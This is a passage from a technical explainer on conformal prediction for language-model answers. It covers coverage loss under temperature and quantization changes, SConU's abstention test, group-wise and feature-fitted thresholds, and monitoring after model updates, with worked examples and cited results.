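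The gains were largest where ordinary coverage was lowest. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the method adapts to the shift, but enlarging every set would produce a similar pattern, because coverage that is already high has little room to rise. Their theorem subtracts a coverage gap from the 90%. The gap depends on how much the scores differ between the old and new questions, and the user can't measure that difference without the new answers.

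### A change in temperature

Weighting doesn't help if a model update, a new prompt or a new temperature changes how the model scores the same questions. When the distribution of questions stays the same, every weight is 1, so the threshold doesn't change.

Suppose a sample at temperature 1 is correct with probability 0.9 on the 60% of questions that are easy, and with probability 0.4 on the rest. Every question has one wrong alternative, and each answer is a single token. The user draws ten samples per question, scores each answer by one minus its frequency, and calibrates on many questions at temperature 1 with α = 0.10. The resulting threshold is 0.7, so the prediction sets keep every answer that appears at least three times. The table shows what happens if the user then changes only the temperature.

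| Temperature | Probability of the correct answer, hard questions | Chance that the set keeps it | Coverage, all questions | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 90% | 96% | 1.63 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 83% | 93% | 1.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 64% | 86% | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 22% | 69% | 1.09 |

Lowering the temperature makes the model give its more likely answer more often, whether or not that answer is correct. On the hard questions, the wrong answer gains samples and the correct one more often falls below three samples. Coverage drops, but the prediction sets also get smaller, which makes the system look more certain.

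Recalibrating at temperature 0.5 would raise the threshold to 0.8 and coverage to about 94%. But at temperature 0, the model would never give the correct answer to a hard question, so coverage could not exceed 60%.

Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) measured this effect on real models in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*. They used token probabilities, which sample frequencies estimate when answers are one token long. They tested eight models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters in 12 settings, combining four temperatures with three levels of numerical precision. Lowering the precision, called quantization, lets a model run in less memory. The table gives the models' average coverage at temperature 0.5 and four-bit precision, with a 90% target.

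| Dataset | Calibrated in the same setting | Average over the 11 other settings | Worst other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On a fourth dataset, which tests commands for mobile phones, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on the task, and Doula and Mühlhäuser found no simple rule for predicting it. The table shows a demanding case because it uses a temperature of 0.5, the lowest they tested. Across all four temperatures at four-bit precision, coverage on MMLU-Pro with mismatched calibration averaged 84.2%.

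They conclude that temperature and quantization can each cause the loss alone, but their comparisons don't separate the two. Even when they fixed the running model's temperature, nine of the 11 other calibration settings used a different temperature from the running model.

If the setting can vary in use, a user can calibrate separately for each one and keep the largest threshold. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that this gives the target coverage in every setting that was calibrated, but it makes the sets larger. In the temperature example, the largest of the four thresholds is 0.9, which keeps every sampled answer. At temperature 1, the average set would grow from 1.37 to 1.79 answers. Pooling the calibration data from all the settings is less safe because it guarantees coverage only on average across them. On MMLU-Pro, pooled calibration gave 68.6% coverage at temperature 0.5 and four-bit precision.

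The text around a question can also change its scores. Using token probabilities, Hu and Su (2026) found in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* that coverage fell from 90% to 74% when the prompt showed other models agreeing on a wrong answer.

### Declining unfamiliar questions

Instead of adjusting the threshold, a system can decline questions that look unlike the calibration set. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SConU*, do this with a conformal p-value. They measure the uncertainty u of each question by the entropy of its answers, computed from token probabilities or sample frequencies. For a new question,

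p = (1 + number of calibration questions with uncertainty of at least u) / (n + 1)

A small p-value means that few calibration questions were this uncertain. SConU declines the question if p is at or below a level δ, which the experiments set equal to α. The remaining questions get ordinary prediction sets.

SConU-Pro, a stricter version of SConU, counts a calibration question only if its own prediction set, calibrated on the other questions, contains the correct answer. Suppose 11 of 99 calibration questions are at least as uncertain as the new one. Then p is 0.12, which is above δ = 0.10, so SConU answers. If the prediction sets for five of those 11 missed the correct answer, SConU-Pro counts only the other six, so p is 0.07 and it declines to answer.

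The largest effects appeared when calibration and test questions came from different subjects. Wang and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro, using frequency scores and a target error rate of 28%. When they calibrated on psychology questions, the prediction sets missed the correct answer on 83% of maths questions. With SConU's filter, the miss rate fell to 15%. Some other combinations of subjects still slightly exceeded the target after filtering, but SConU-Pro brought them within it.

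The 15% applies only to the questions that SConU kept. Before filtering, 17% of the maths questions had a set with the correct answer. If filtering did not change the sets, a kept group with 85% coverage can contain at most 0.17/0.85 = 20% of the questions, so SConU filtered out at least 80%. With psychology as the calibration subject, many sets in other subjects were also empty before filtering, and a user would have noticed those failures without a p-value.

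Wang and colleagues also report that SConU corrects violations within a single subject, but the evidence for this is weak. On health questions with Qwen-2-7B, the average miss rate over 100 random splits fell from 10.2% to 9.4% at a target of 10%. Random splits of one pool are exchangeable by construction. The standard deviation of the miss rate across splits was 2.9 percentage points, so chance could easily explain an average 0.2 points above the target.

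For SConU, Wang and colleagues prove that a question exchangeable with the calibration set is declined with probability at most δ. They claim the same for SConU-Pro, but it leaves some questions out of the count, which can only lower the p-value. If the sets miss exactly the most uncertain 10% of questions, SConU-Pro declines about 20% of ordinary questions at δ = 0.10.

Neither result guarantees 1 − α coverage among the questions that remain. If the new questions are exchangeable with the calibration set, at most a share α of all questions are misses and SConU keeps at least 1 − δ of them. Therefore

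P(miss | kept) ≤ α / (1 − δ)

The bound is 11.1% when both levels are 0.10, and 38.9% when both are 0.28. There is no bound for questions that aren't exchangeable, because a question can pass the test without resembling the calibration data. For exchangeable questions, a user could restore the usual guarantee by fixing an entropy cut-off on separate data and applying it to both the calibration questions and new ones.

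The test also flags only unusually high uncertainty, so a unanimous wrong answer always passes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that two questions can have the same uncertainty even when most answers to one are right and most answers to the other are wrong.

### Coverage by set size and by group

Without further assumptions, a method can achieve exact coverage on every individual question only by using sets too large to be useful. For example, a system that returns all possible answers with 90% probability and an empty set otherwise has 90% coverage on every question but gives the user no useful information. Practical methods therefore aim for coverage within groups of questions.

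Size-stratified coverage groups questions by the size of their prediction sets and measures coverage in each group, which can reveal misses concentrated in single-answer sets. With Vicuna-7B on clinical questions and a target error rate of 30%, Wang and colleagues found miss rates of 32% for sets of one answer, 38% for two and 21% for three. SConU-Pro lowered the rate to 30% for sets of two and 7% for sets of three, but it stayed at 32% for single-answer sets. Large sets can be rare, so their measured coverage may vary widely by chance.

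Set size is useful for checking a system, whereas a topic or a predicted difficulty can also serve for calibration. The user computes a separate threshold from each group's calibration questions, which gives

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X belongs to group g) ≥ 1 − α

for every group. The rule for assigning questions must work without the reference answer and can't depend on the calibration scores. CAELUM's classifier, which predicts whether the samples will contain a correct answer, is one such rule.

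In the example with 160 easy and 40 hard questions, separate calibration gives a threshold of 1 for easy questions and 3 for hard ones. Compared with the shared threshold of 2, coverage falls from 100% to 94% on easy questions and rises from 75% to 100% on hard ones. If every question has at least three answer groups, the average set shrinks from 2 answers to 1.4. Because each group meets the 90% target separately, overall coverage remains at least 90% if the proportion of hard questions changes.

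This approach is less reliable when groups are small. Dividing 1,000 calibration questions evenly among 20 topics leaves 50 for each. For scores without ties, a topic's coverage then has a standard deviation of about four percentage points across calibration sets. In very small groups, the threshold may be infinite.

### A threshold that changes with difficulty

Cherian and colleagues' filter for claims fits a threshold to features of the question instead of using separate groups. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) applies the same idea to sampled answers, in a method called conditional factuality control (CFC).

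1. Sample several candidate answers and have a separate model, the verifier, score each one. Lower scores are better.
2. For each calibration question, record the lowest score of any correct candidate.
3. Choose features of the question, such as the average verifier score of its candidates, and use quantile regression to estimate the 1 − α quantile of the recorded scores from these features. The regression includes the new question with a trial score s.
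4. Find the largest s that is at or below its own fitted quantile. This is the new question's threshold, and CFC keeps the candidates that score at or below it.

Including the new question in the regression has the same purpose as the "+ 1" in the ordinary threshold. The guarantee is

E[f(X) · 1(the set contains a correct answer)] / E[f(X)] ≥ 1 − α

for every non-negative function f that is a weighted sum of the features. If f is 1 for a group and 0 elsewhere, this is coverage within that group. If f is a likelihood ratio, it is coverage after the corresponding covariate shift. A method that uses only a few smooth features therefore protects against some changes in the mix of questions, but it doesn't guarantee coverage in every narrow band of difficulty.

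On GSM8K, Ye and colleagues used five samples per question from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a verifier with 72 billion parameters. They sorted the test questions into five equal groups by average verifier score. The table gives the results at a 95% target.

| Method | Coverage | Coverage in the worst group | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked candidate only | 96.42% | 86.52% | 1.00 |
| One threshold for all questions | 95.09% | 79.85% | 4.73 |
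| Fitted threshold without the conformal correction | 94.91% | 88.48% | 4.01 |
| CFC, shortened sets | 94.82% | 88.48% | 2.35 |
| CFC, full sets with a safety margin | 95.24% | 88.79% | 4.59 |

Compared with one threshold for all questions, CFC raised coverage in the worst group by almost nine points and halved the average set size. But the fitted threshold did equally well in the worst group without the correction, so most of the improvement in coverage came from adjusting for difficulty. The smaller sets came mainly from a separate step that keeps accepted candidates in the order the model produced them, up to the one with the best score. This step can drop a correct answer that comes later, so the theorem applies only to the full sets.

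Returning just the top-ranked candidate gave higher overall coverage than CFC with less than half the set size. Its coverage in the worst group was only two points lower, a difference smaller than the variation between data splits.

Ye and colleagues took their scores from a verifier and used agreement only on TriviaQA, where the entropy of the answers was one sign of difficulty. They combined entropy with verifier scores to divide the questions into hard and easy groups. At a 70% target, one threshold for all questions covered 49.3% of the worse group, while CFC with full sets covered 69.2%. CFC covered 53.2% when entropy was the only feature. The comparison favours the version with both features, because it was calibrated on the same two groups that Ye and colleagues used to measure coverage.

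### Monitoring and recalibration

After updating the model or changing its settings, the user can rerun the old calibration questions. Their reference answers usually remain valid, so this requires more sampling but no new labels. If the correct answers' scores have changed, the model now responds differently to the same questions, and the user can compute a new threshold from the new scores.

If the scores on the old questions haven't changed, the user can check whether the questions have. Entropy, set sizes and the share of empty sets require no reference answers, and a sudden change in any of them is a warning. But a shift towards questions that the model answers unanimously and wrongly could make all three look better. They also wouldn't show that an election had made an old answer wrong.

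Detecting those failures requires checking some live answers against the truth. If the error rate is at its target of 0.10, a user who checks 200 randomly chosen questions can expect about 20 misses and has less than a 5% chance of finding 28 or more. If coverage had fallen to 85%, the user would find 28 or more only about two-thirds of the time.

An overall coverage check can also miss a failure on one topic. If coverage falls from 90% to 50% on a topic that makes up a tenth of the questions, the average falls only to 86%, and a random sample of 200 contains about 20 questions on that topic. Checking a fixed number of questions from each important topic makes such a failure easier to find, and the same labelled questions can then be used to recalibrate for that topic.
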